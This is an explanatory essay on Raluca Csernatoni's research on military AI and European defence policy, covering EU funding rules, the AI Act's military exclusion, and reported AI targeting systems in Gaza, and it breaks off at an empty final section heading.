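# Raluca Csernatoni on Military AI, Autonomous Weapons and European Defence

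## Csernatoni's work and the European rules it addresses

Military AI means artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling repairs and analysing intelligence to selecting targets. In Europe, national governments command the forces, the European Union pays for part of the research, and NATO plans the defence of most of the same countries. Raluca Csernatoni, a scholar of international relations in Brussels, studies what these institutions want from the technology and which rules bind them when they use it.

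Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of an American think tank, and a professor at the Brussels School of Governance of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Her think tank biography, Carnegie Endowment's *Raluca Csernatoni*, also lists a doctorate from Central European University and a postdoctoral post at Charles University in Prague. In Prague she studied how drones and other dual-use (civilian and military) technologies affect EU defence, according to ITIF's *Raluca Csernatoni*, a profile published by a Washington technology think tank. By 2020 she was writing about drones and AI together, in a book chapter with Chantal Lavallée. Since then she has focused on what the EU and NATO call emerging and disruptive technologies, such as AI, quantum computing and autonomy, which they expect to change warfare.

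The academic entries below come from Csernatoni's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), hosted by CSDS, her university research centre. She is the sole author of each text unless its entry names someone else.

- *Between Rhetoric and Practice* (2019): peer-reviewed article in *Critical Military Studies* on the European drone sector
- *The EU's Hegemonic Imaginaries* (2022): peer-reviewed article in *European Security*
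- *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence* (2023): peer-reviewed article in *Geopolitics*, with Bruno Oliveira Martins
- *Weaponizing Innovation?* (July 2023): policy paper on AI projects in EU security and defence
- *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (July 2024): policy article for Carnegie Europe
- *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025): peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*, with several co-authors
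- E-International Relations' *Interview* (November 2025): interview
- Carnegie Europe's *Europe Inside Out* (January 2026): podcast discussion with the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey
- *The Fog of AI War* (April 2026): commentary
- *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* (June 2026): commentary
- *When AI Agents Attack* (July 2026): policy paper on autonomous cyber operations, with Patryk Pawlak

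Two terms from Csernatoni's academic work recur in her policy writing. An imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable or inevitable future that guides policy and spending. Technological sovereignty is the ability to develop, obtain and use critical technology without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers.

Csernatoni's account of AI targeting in Gaza and Iran carries less weight than a peer-reviewed study would. It appears in *The Fog of AI War*, a short commentary that was not peer reviewed and relies on press reports, often marked as such ("reportedly"). The EU partly funded the commentary through a cyber diplomacy project on which Csernatoni leads a team. However, according to the published text, she alone is responsible for its contents, and she is quite critical of the EU.

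### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the wider field

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a single definition, but Israel's Harpy fits the one given here. The Harpy is a munition that flies over an area, detects enemy radars by their emissions and dives into them. Its operators choose the area and launch it without picking out a particular radar.

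A decision-support system is software that ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. As Csernatoni describes it, Lavender used surveillance data to give tens of thousands of Palestinian men a probabilistic score, and human analysts reviewed its recommendations. It is used before the strike in the targeting cycle and does not fire weapons itself. The cycle consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding on a strike, striking, and assessing the result.

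Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or non-autonomous. The American LUCAS attack drone, which US forces first used in combat against Iran in February 2026, steers by vision-based object recognition instead of fixed satellite coordinates. Csernatoni does not call it an autonomous weapon, and object recognition alone would not make it one. With the same hardware, a drone might use its camera to follow a target that a person has already chosen or to find one by itself.

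Diplomats and lawyers usually discuss such cases in terms of meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must have enough information, time and authority to decide on the use of force. A person who formally makes the decision can still fall short of this standard, for instance through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

Csernatoni wants a definition of military AI that covers both kinds of system and much more. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, she objects that people often reduce the subject to a race for "killer robots". United Nations talks encouraged this, because for years they took place mainly in a group of governmental experts whose mandate was LAWS. Such a debate leaves out logistics, intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, training, forecasting and battle management. She also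 calls military AI a strategic enabler, meaning that it improves the performance of a whole military rather than being a single weapon. Clapp (2025), in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, also finds that discussion dwells on killer robots although the applications are much broader.

Her other reason is that armed forces can adapt AI systems that companies built for civilian tasks. In 2024 Csernatoni found this creep into military use more troubling than a future "Oppenheimer moment". By June 2026 she was pointing to the foundation models that automate office work, which can also be used for intelligence analysis, targeting support or cyber defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of these uses.

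The wide definition of military AI includes both a program that orders spare parts and one that scores people as possible targets, and no sensible rule would treat them alike. The definition is useful for seeing what armies do with AI, but a regulator would still have to sort the uses by risk. One forum that covers the broad subject is REAIM, the international summit series on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands opened in 2023 in collaboration with South Korea.

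International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) governs attacks regardless of the software used, and it binds states and commanders with or without an EU law on AI. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances.

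### Who decides what in European defence

The EU has a role in defence, but it has no army and no authority to decide how national armies fight. Csernatoni wrote in 2024 that "Security and defense are not EU competencies", though the same article cites the European Defence Fund as proof that member states can act together.

National governments in the EU raise and command their own forces, choose and buy the weapons, set the rules for using them and license most arms exports. The EU treaties leave responsibility for national security solely to each member state.

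Governments also act jointly through the EU's Common Security and Defence Policy. The policy is intergovernmental, meaning that ministers from the member states make the decisions in the Council. They usually need unanimity, so one government can block a military mission. Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for joint military projects, is also intergovernmental.

Clapp describes how the European Commission, the EU's executive, has expanded its role in defence through market-driven and industrial initiatives and has tied civilian research programmes more closely to defence. Its main instrument for research is the European Defence Fund (EDF), which provides €9.453 billion for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. Two thirds of that goes to development and one third to research, and between 4 and 8 percent of the total must support disruptive technologies.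 The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The Commission selects the projects and awards the money, but a committee of national representatives votes on its work programmes and awards. Applicants seeking money for a prototype must show that at least two participating countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. The EU does not own the results of the development projects it funds. Only governments can order the weapons, and member states keep control of export policy.

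The sums are modest compared with national budgets. The EDF averages about €1.35 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the €14.4 billion that Clapp estimates the EU and its members spend annually on military research and development. Newer instruments have expanded the EU's role. SAFE offers up to €150 billion in loans for joint procurement, and in October 2026 ministers adopted AGILE, a €115 million programme for smaller firms that develop emerging and disruptive defence products (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026).

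NATO is separate from the EU, but 23 of the 27 EU members belong to it. Its members promise to defend each other, agree on the capabilities each should provide and set common technical standards so that their forces can work together. NATO decides by consensus and does not make laws for its members. The division of responsibilities between NATO and the EU is still disputed. Csernatoni noted in June 2026 that several governments remain wary of Commission-led defence projects and insist that capability choices belong to member states and NATO.

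### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices and imposes duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. It also covers systems that have not been placed on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

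The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion depend on a system's purpose, not on the type of technology or customer. Under Recital 24 of the Act, which explains the exclusion, a system with both military and non-military purposes falls within the law, and its provider has to comply. This would apply to a company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force. A version built for the army alone would be excluded, as would a civilian product that an army uses only for military purposes. Lavender would be exempt if Europeans used it only for military purposes.

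The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The military exclusion kept its wording, including the word "exclusively", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's compilation of the amended text.

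### The limit on European Defence Fund money

Article 10(6) of the EDF Regulation bars funding for any product or technology that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans without the "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets the weapons select and engage. Early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes may still receive funding.

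In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the British disarmament group Article 36, Turek (2024) traces how the clause came about. The Commission's proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble. The European Parliament then proposed a binding exclusion for weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". Negotiations narrowed this to the final text, which requires only the "possibility" of control, applies only to strikes against humans and makes defensive exceptions. All 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek calls the regulation the first legally binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

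The clause is also limited. It governs the EU budget, as Turek points out, and leaves member states free to develop the same weapons with their own money. A weapon like the Harpy seems to fall outside it because it targets radars rather than people, although a radar may well have a crew. Read literally, the clause could also allow funding for a weapon whose operator can intervene but seldom does. How the Commission interprets the clause in practice matters a great deal, and Turek recommended inviting its officials to explain this at international meetings.

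Decision-support software is not a weapon, so the clause does not apply to it, but the Fund's ethics procedure can. Applicants assess their own project, the Commission screens the proposals with independent experts, and those that raise serious ethical issues get a fuller assessment. The guidelines that Turek examined include questions about which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. For software that supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important aspects. The Commission must reject a proposal that it finds ethically unacceptable. An applicant proposing a system like Lavender would therefore have to answer questions under the EDF that it would not have to answer under the AI Act.

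The EU has since changed the rules around the clause. On 9 October 2026 ministers adopted a package of defence laws, announced in the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026), and one of them alters how the Commission runs the Fund. Negotiators had settled its text in May. The preamble, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the reasons for the changes: simpler award criteria, multi-year programmes, more freedom to delegate management, and funding for tests in Ukraine under realistic operational conditions. None of these reasons concerns autonomous weapons.

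A more serious problem is that the clause covers only the EDF, which ends on 31 December 2027. Governments are negotiating a European Competitiveness Fund that would take over defence research and repeal the EDF Regulation. The repeal is stated in the title of another Council of the EU *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Unless the new law contains its own version of Article 10(6), the exclusion will not apply to the defence research that the new fund pays for.

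## How AI came to be treated as a strategic enabler of European defence

The European Defence Fund departed from a long-standing restriction on EU military spending. The EU treaties forbid charging military operations to the common budget, and for years EU research money could go only to projects that also had a civilian use. Csernatoni points out in *The EU's Defense Ambitions* (2021) that arms companies still benefited from those projects. She gives language a large part in explaining how the EU went on to pay openly for military technology, including AI. Across her texts from 2021 to 2025, the explanation has four steps. People describe a technology as disruptive and inevitable, officials and firms repeat the description, money and institutions follow, and the spending then seems to confirm the description.

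### From a description to a budget

The Commission described technology as an enabler before the current excitement about AI. In a 2004 passage that Csernatoni quotes, it wanted to use technology as a "force enabler" for a secure Europe and complained that the line between civil and defence research stood in the way. Anyone who accepts this description has already accepted most of the policy, which is to fund research across that line. The Commission still argues in much the same way. *From AI to Quantum* (2025), a Commission news article about the EDF, opens by claiming that AI and other new technologies are "rapidly transforming the nature of modern warfare", and concludes in the next sentence that European industry must develop and deliver them faster and at scale.

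Much of the repetition happened in expert and advisory groups, where defence companies sat with EU officials while national parliaments and non-governmental organisations were largely absent. These groups often advised the Commission before a programme started, while its priorities were still undecided. According to Csernatoni, more and more of their members and others in these circles saw advanced technology as a "silver bullet" for security problems and for Europe's competitiveness. In December 2013 the heads of government took up the argument. They called for a more innovative and competitive defence industry and welcomed the Commission's plan to examine how its civilian research programme could benefit defence. Csernatoni reads their wording as a justification for getting past the budget restriction.

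EU defence funding came in stages, starting with grants signed in 2016 under a small Pilot Project. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research followed with €90 million for 2017 to 2019, then the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) with €500 million for 2019 and 2020, and then the EDF. The Commission also created a department for defence industry and space, which manages the Fund.

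The fourth step comes from *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays that grew out of a seminar in The Hague. In the introduction, Csernatoni, Dennis Broeders and Lise Andersen argue that innovation trends look inevitable but often rest on hype, mythmaking and the storylines of venture capital. They write of a "self-fulfilling prophecy of inevitable AI-driven militarism". The prophecy could fulfil itself once a government has an AI budget, an office to spend it and suppliers who depend on it. Companies would then build more military AI, and its spread would look like evidence that nobody could have stopped it.

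The three also worry about what such stories leave out. They borrow the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck, meaning that accidents are part of a technology from the start. They also take up Walter Benjamin's warning that polished images of war can make violence seem clean and routine.

In a separate essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, Marijn Hoijtink explains why failed projects may not break the circle. Armed forces have adopted Silicon Valley's view that failure is a necessary part of progress, so they can answer criticism of one experiment by pointing to the lessons learned or to the promise of the next. Her examples come mostly from Ukraine and the US military. For the EU, this last step remains the least documented of the four. Showing it would require evaluations of finished projects and evidence that funders continued despite poor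 results.

### Temporality, performativity and imagination

In *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence*, Csernatoni and Bruno Oliveira Martins analyse claims that a technology is disruptive, dividing the idea of disruption into three axes. Calling a technology disruptive assumes that events were following a course and that the technology interrupts it. The claim can also help bring about the future it describes, "although not always".

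Temporality covers speed, the feeling of acceleration, and the anxiety that goes with it. The analyst asks which line of development a technology is supposed to break and who feels hurried by it. AGILE, the EU's new programme for smaller defence firms, is a good case because it is meant to be faster than the EDF. The first EDF calls closed in December 2021, and the results followed in July 2022, according to the European Commission's *European Defence Fund 2021 Calls for Proposals* (2022). One of the AI projects chosen then had a planned duration of 42 months. AGILE can cover all of a firm's eligible costs and reimburse work the firm has already done, as Euronews (2026) reported before ministers adopted the programme. It was expected to fund 20 to 30 projects, most of them receiving between €1 million and €5 million. The drawback of this haste is that a funder that pays for work after the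 fact has less chance to shape it or to raise ethical questions before it begins.

Performativity is the power of a claim to have effects whether or not it is true. If a state credibly announces a weapon that would change how wars are fought, its rivals may respond before anyone has seen the weapon work. Csernatoni and Martins give blockchain as a civilian example. Its promoters promised a revolution that did not come, but it still produced cryptocurrencies, which spread without regulation until they crashed.

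The EDF reserves between €378 million and €756 million over seven years for disruptive technologies, so someone has to decide what qualifies. A 2021 Commission action plan on the civil, defence and space industries defines disruption as "a radical rather than an incremental change". The plan uses the word "disruptive" eight times in 17 pages, but Csernatoni and Martins object that it never explains what counts as radical, or whether the change should be in the technology, the armed forces or the market. This loose definition makes it easier to call a technology disruptive.

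Imagination covers the imaginaries attached to a technology, which influence what people prioritise and whom they leave behind. The EDIDP funded a project called AI4DEF, whose partners set out to build an "AI LabStore", a shared software library of tested AI techniques for armed forces to use at various stages from observing a situation to acting on it. The library was tried out on situational awareness and planning. According to *Project kick-off*, a page from Arctur, one of the firms involved, the partners also presented the project as a way to strengthen European sovereignty. Arctur records that it had 22 partners from ten countries and a budget of €7.1 million, and ran from December 2021 to November 2024. That budget is small for such an aim, which suggests that much of the project's appeal lay in the larger vision.

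The three axes don't show whether a technology works. A drone swarm could have a sense of urgency, an effective label and an attractive future attached to it whether it wins battles or never leaves the laboratory. The framework is also less hostile to military technology than its vocabulary may suggest. The Norwegian defence ministry partly funded the research, and a version for policymakers from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) recommends the same three axes as a way to "potentiate the strategic benefits of technology".

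### The 2023 study of EU projects

Csernatoni's policy paper *Weaponizing Innovation?* traces AI through four EU funding programmes: the Pilot Project, the Preparatory Action, the EDIDP and the EDF. It also covers the European Defence Agency, through which national ministries cooperate on equipment and research.

The projects in these programmes differ widely in size and purpose. Under the Pilot Project, EuroSWARM received €434,000 for a year's work on a swarm of different unmanned sensor platforms, as Maggiani reported when the grants were signed. Five years later, the EDF put €18.5 million into the 42-month FaRADAI project. It aims to develop "frugal" AI systems, which learn from their surroundings and users at reasonable cost, without expert developers stepping in. A Greek research centre coordinates the project, and the European Commission's *FaRADAI* (2022) lists Thales, Leonardo, Rheinmetall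 and Safran among its members.

Larger grants have followed. A cyber defence project from the 2023 EDF calls receives €26 million for software agents that handle incidents with full or partial autonomy, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent*. The Finnish company Patria leads a project on adaptive swarms with €45 million of EU money, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Patria to lead EUR 45 million EU-funded AI warfare adaptive swarm platform*. Patria's project receives about a hundred times the EuroSWARM grant, but EuroSWARM was a one-year project from 2016, so the two are hard to compare fairly.

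Csernatoni found no EU vision that joined such efforts together. She wrote that without a clear position on military AI and its responsible development, these efforts risk becoming "scattered pieces of an absent overarching intellectual puzzle". Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022) had similarly concluded in *Artificial intelligence and EU security* that the EU lacked both a leading AI industry and a coherent defence strategy, and so had few means beyond regulation to set global standards.

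In the 2023 paper, Csernatoni also warns that putting AI into security and defence across the EU legitimises a "geopolitical and militaristic imaginary of innovation", which may not fit the EU's promises of trustworthy, human-centred AI. This warning is probably consistent with the paper's finding that the EU has no vision, because an imaginary is much vaguer than a strategy. A general belief that Europe needs AI for its safety and sovereignty is enough to get a project funded, but it does not help anyone choose between a sensor swarm and a cyber defence agent, or decide what either should be forbidden to do.

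### Two uses of "strategic enabler"

In EU documents, strategic enablers are assets that the rest of a force depends on. The European Commission's *EDF 2023 Call Results* (2024) lists ten such projects worth more than €300 million, in strategic airlift, space communications, medical assets, cyber defence, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. AI is not listed separately, though it could be part of several of these.

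Csernatoni applies the term to AI itself, and in 2024 she used it in her own voice to describe real gains in speed and analysis. That year she and Martins also wrote *Innovative*, a briefing for the European Parliament, which described a "profound shift" in weapons, intelligence gathering, battlefield awareness and decision-making (Csernatoni and Martins, 2024). They were uncertain about the shift's timing and size, but concluded that Europe could lead responsibly only by "staying ahead of the curve".

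A year later, Csernatoni and colleagues questioned the same phrase in the introduction to *Myth, Power, and Agency*. They observe that people depict swarming drones, surveillance tools and targeting systems either as "strategic enablers" that bring utopian efficiency and speed, or as leading to machine-run extinction. In their view, both pictures hide the underlying political and ethical choices.

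Csernatoni can consistently hold that AI is useful and that it is oversold. On the January 2026 podcast, Europe Inside Out's *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, she said that AI now cuts decision times to seconds, and also that much of it is brittle, noisy and dependent on human workarounds. The two claims need different evidence. Trials and combat records can show whether AI makes an army faster or better informed, but not who gained from the promise that it would. Her own role is also somewhat awkward. By the logic of the 2023 article, a parliamentary briefing that urges Europe to stay ahead of the curve helps spread the picture of AI as a strategic enabler.

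In *How to future-proof NATO’s defence innovation and EDT strategy* (2024), a commentary for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Csernatoni accepts that new technology is critical to NATO but warns against relying on it exclusively "to sustain outdated ways of fighting". Military historians have long made a similar point. Andrew Krepinevich's definition of a revolution in military affairs, which she and Martins quote, requires new operational concepts and organisational changes as well as new technology.

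NATO has two main instruments for the purpose. DIANA, its accelerator for start-ups, connects 23 accelerator programmes and 182 test centres. The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion to invest over 15 years, an average of about €67 million a year for the whole alliance. Csernatoni calls the budget modest and sees obstacles that more money would not remove. Start-ups want quick returns, but defence programmes and NATO's plans take many years. Large contractors have little reason to integrate technology that would make them depend on another company. Governments would have to involve their armed forces earlier and change how they buy technology, and richer members might still take most of the contracts.

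### "New defence" and the Ukrainian model

In a roadmap subtitled "Unleashing Disruptive Innovation for Defense Readiness", the Commission now promotes what it calls new defence: cheap, adaptable systems, rapid cycles of innovation, and start-ups alongside the established arms companies. The model is Ukraine, where, as Csernatoni described on Europe Inside Out, engineers, volunteers and small firms reconfigure cheap systems every week and sometimes every day. This approach upsets the usual defence hierarchies and turns private companies and civic groups into arms producers, with questions about their responsibility still unsettled.

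Parts of the model are already spreading west. In May 2026 Germany and Ukraine launched a programme called "Brave Germany", which will include about 5,000 jointly produced strike drones with AI (Desmarais, 2026). Several of the EDF projects selected that spring will pass on up to €60,000 each to start-ups and smaller firms, including Ukrainian ones, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*. Still, these newcomers feature more in discussion of new defence than in its funding. Small and medium-sized firms make up over 38 percent of the participants in that spring's EDF round but receive only about 21 percent of the money.

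Csernatoni is concerned about copying a wartime method in peacetime. Ukrainians innovate under existential pressure, whereas "Europe is not at war". Practices that a country adopts to survive could become normal elsewhere without the legal and social safeguards that peacetime allows. The podcast's host, Thomas de Waal, added that Ukraine is one nation making a single effort, while 27 countries need some direction from above.

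A defence planner might answer that an army needs to learn to adapt quickly before a war begins. Csernatoni's warning would be easier to assess if she had named the practices she would reject. She could start with the new EDF rules on funding tests in Ukraine under operational conditions.

Csernatoni considers rearmament necessary in the present geopolitical situation and wants the public to have more say in how it happens. In her June 2026 commentary, she also called the EU's flagship projects on drones, the eastern border, missiles and satellites necessary, but said they "do not yet add up to a theory of European defense". She argued that a shield shows how Europe might absorb pressure, but shows little about how it would keep the initiative in a conflict.

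Csernatoni wanted the EU's security strategy, then in preparation, to provide the missing blueprint. She argued that it should state which conflicts Europe is preparing for, what military effects it seeks, which political limits it will keep, and how far civilian and military innovation may feed each other. She calls the last of these "strategic conversion", the capacity to turn commercial breakthroughs into military equipment and to bring defence advances back into the wider economy, within limits. At present, she writes, Brussels regulates civilian AI under one logic and industrialises defence under another. As part of her proposals on governance, she also calls on the EU to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

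This is close to her 2023 finding, and the EU had strategy papers in both years. Its 2022 Strategic Compass had already named AI among the technologies essential for "the future battlefield". Csernatoni acknowledges that some people ask whether the EU needs another strategy or should carry out the ones it has. The doubt has some force, because the EU would be setting out what kind of war to prepare for but would not fight that war itself. Her request for limits on the use of civilian research is easier to meet, because the EU controls much of the funding for that research.

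### Military need and competing visions

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a simpler explanation for all this spending, and it is enough to explain the sums without any story about disruptive technology. EU defence spending rose by 19 percent in 2024, to 1.9 percent of GDP, according to Oxford Analytica, a consultancy that links the growth of military AI to the boom in defence investment after the invasion. The EU has loosened its deficit rules for defence at the request of 16 governments. If every member used the full allowance, that would add €650 billion over four years.

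Some history also supports the claim that military research benefits the civilian economy. *Security and competitiveness* (2025), a brief from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, notes that the US Air Force chose Texas Instruments' integrated circuits for its Minuteman missiles and that sales then surged. Such defence spending helped build the American computer industry.

The timing supports Csernatoni's argument, however. The Pilot Project, its two successors and the first EDF calls all came before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, so the invasion cannot explain why the EU began to fund defence research, though it can explain why governments later spent so much more. Even for the earlier period, narrative is only one possible explanation. In the 2021 paper, Csernatoni herself lists several others: Brexit, an unreliable United States, shrinking national defence budgets and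 global competition in technology.

Her method cannot separate these causes, because official documents and programme histories show how officials justified their decisions but not what they would have done without the justification. She also gives less attention to the member states, which have considerable control through the EDF's committee. Lappas (2025) notes in *Adapting not emulating* that only two of the 33 topics in the 2025 call were open to proposals on any theme. Governments mostly tell the industry what they want, and they may want it because they believe the story about AI or because their officers have watched drones being used in Ukraine.

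The story is more plausible as an explanation of the choice of technologies than of total spending, and even there it competes with another vision. Mawdsley and Martins (2025), in *War economy vs European Silicon Valley?*, identify two main visions of Europe's defence since 2022. One is of a war economy that rearms on an industrial scale, and the other focuses on disruptive, dual-use technology. Their supporters disagree about time, financing and what European defence fundamentally is. The visions can coexist, but they lead to different policies.

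Martins helped devise the three axes, so this refinement comes from within the same school. It also weakens any account in which a single imaginary drives European policy. The SAFE loans for joint procurement are worth up to about 1,300 times AGILE's budget. The comparison is rough, since Csernatoni also counts SAFE among the initiatives that favour new technology, and governments can use the loans to buy drones as well as shells. The blueprint she asks for would have to specify how much of each Europe needs.

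## How AI changes human judgement in targeting

Software increasingly helps armies decide where to fire, whether they use shells or drones. In *The Fog of AI War*, Csernatoni argues that AI can leave a person formally in charge of a strike but with no real chance to contest it. The "fog of war" traditionally meant that commanders knew too little, but she uses the phrase for a situation in which they receive more scores, lists and recommendations than anyone can evaluate. The neat presentation also hides how little they know about where this output comes from.

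### From surveillance data to an approved strike

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, gives the fullest public account of how Lavender produced a recommendation. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the process to Abraham. Developers trained the software on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to look for the same characteristics in everyone else. It analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

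Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. An analyst reviewed the name, other software sent an alert when the person entered the family home, and an officer approved the bombing after considering how many civilians it might kill. One officer recalled that they attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. An analyst who judged one name at a time could easily miss that the working definition of a militant had widened.

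Csernatoni expects a meaningful review to cover the identification of the target, the proportionality of the attack and the decision whether to strike at all. AI systems produce output so quickly and in such volume that reviewers have less time for this, and the systems' opacity leaves reviewers with no grounds for disagreeing. On Europe Inside Out, she said that AI is moving from supporting decisions to structuring them. Jessica Dorsey, the international lawyer who appeared with her, used the term "algorithmic distancing" to describe how AI moves soldiers away from the decision, as earlier technology moved them physically away from the battlefield.

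Ingvild Bode makes the critique more precise in her essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency*. Drawing on work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, she argues that people in the loop can ensure accountability only if they have authority, information, time and the capacity to deliberate. An inspector could check these conditions more easily than whether human control is "meaningful". According to the officers, the analysts using Lavender lacked most of them. They had seconds for each name, did not have to look at the raw intelligence, and were told to treat the result more or less as an order.

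Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 167 hours at ten minutes each. The longer review would occupy seven people working around the clock for a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many people, so a high volume of recommendations leads to twenty-second reviews only if commanders also decide that more targets matter more than better checks. Even ten minutes may be far too little. According to Abraham, officers before the war had to complete a long process of cross-checking evidence to approve killing one person at home.

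### The benefits that Csernatoni grants

Csernatoni accepts that military AI saves lives, and gives three examples. In Ukraine, developers retrained AI on classified battlefield data, which raised the rate at which drones engaged their targets. In missile defence, Israeli command systems assign interceptors to incoming missiles and coordinate American THAAD batteries, Aegis ships and Israel's own launchers, so that the defenders do not waste interceptors on the same target. Her third example is the LUCAS drone, which the Americans made by reverse-engineering the Iranian Shahed. She credits its object recognition with making it more precise than the Shahed and less harmful to civilians.

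Csernatoni offers no figures for any of these claims. The missile defence example is persuasive without them, because a person could not assign interceptors by hand in the time available. The claim about LUCAS needs more support. Better recognition helps a drone hit the object its operators intended, but does not protect civilians if the operators chose the wrong object.

Few figures are available on how accurately AI recognises objects. Maven, the main American targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures, which Air Force Times took from Pentagon data published in 2024, may understate the accuracy of current systems. They also measure only recognition, and a fast system that correctly identifies six objects in ten may still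 help an analyst who would otherwise have looked at only a few images.

### Tracing the Lavender and Gospel figures

Csernatoni writes that human analysts spent 20 seconds "on average" on each Lavender recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. Abraham's original report gives no average. One senior officer, called B. in the report, said that he would spend 20 seconds on each target at that stage and do dozens a day. He was describing his own practice, although other officers also said that they only had to check the target's sex. B. added that permission to bomb still depended on a separate review of the expected civilian harm.

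The account is damaging even without the average. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent had some affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender for general use. At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked would have been marked wrongly. This figure is only an illustration, because the error rate probably changed with the threshold. Checking that a target was male could not have caught a mistake that B. described as common, in which Lavender marked a civilian man who had been given a militant's old phone.

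B. also defended the system. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious argument, since people in war often make decisions while angry and exhausted. It would justify checking their decisions against a score, but not dropping human review of the score.

Csernatoni's comparison for Gospel needs more correction. She writes that the system generated 200 infrastructure recommendations in under two weeks, whereas officers might have produced 50 in a year. The nearest source is an estimate by Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government. He told Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, that Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days,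 while 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 in 300 days. Mimran was estimating capacity, and his targets included individual fighters and rocket launchers as well as buildings. In an interview with AFCEA, an American military communications association, he said the software would take a week to ten days and put the human team at 20 to 30 officers.

The flat figure of 50 a year matches a remark by Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military. In Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, he compares it with the 100 new targets a day that a directorate of hundreds of people using AI produced during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. Output rose about 700-fold by Kochavi's numbers and 50- to 120-fold by Mimran's. Both increases are very large, but a ratio that takes one figure from each man would be unreliable.

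The training data for such a system can also omit the potential targets that reviewers reject. According to Brumfiel, a US security institute found after the 2021 conflict that the Israeli military had not kept data on the potential targets its analysts discarded. Developers therefore had many examples of targets but few of things that people had judged not to be targets, which biased the training. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

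The Israeli military (IDF) rejects six officers' account of Lavender. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must independently verify every target and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. This response addresses what the rules required rather than what the officers said they and their colleagues did.

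The denial that any prediction takes place is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the Israeli military favoured speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

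Commanders, rather than Lavender, were responsible for some of the worst practices the officers described. The officers said commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and used unguided bombs on such targets to save expensive ones. Lavender supplied enough names for many more people to be killed under these policies. Csernatoni writes that speed overwhelmed scrutiny, but the officers' accounts suggest that commanders had also chosen to have little scrutiny.

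### The school in Minab

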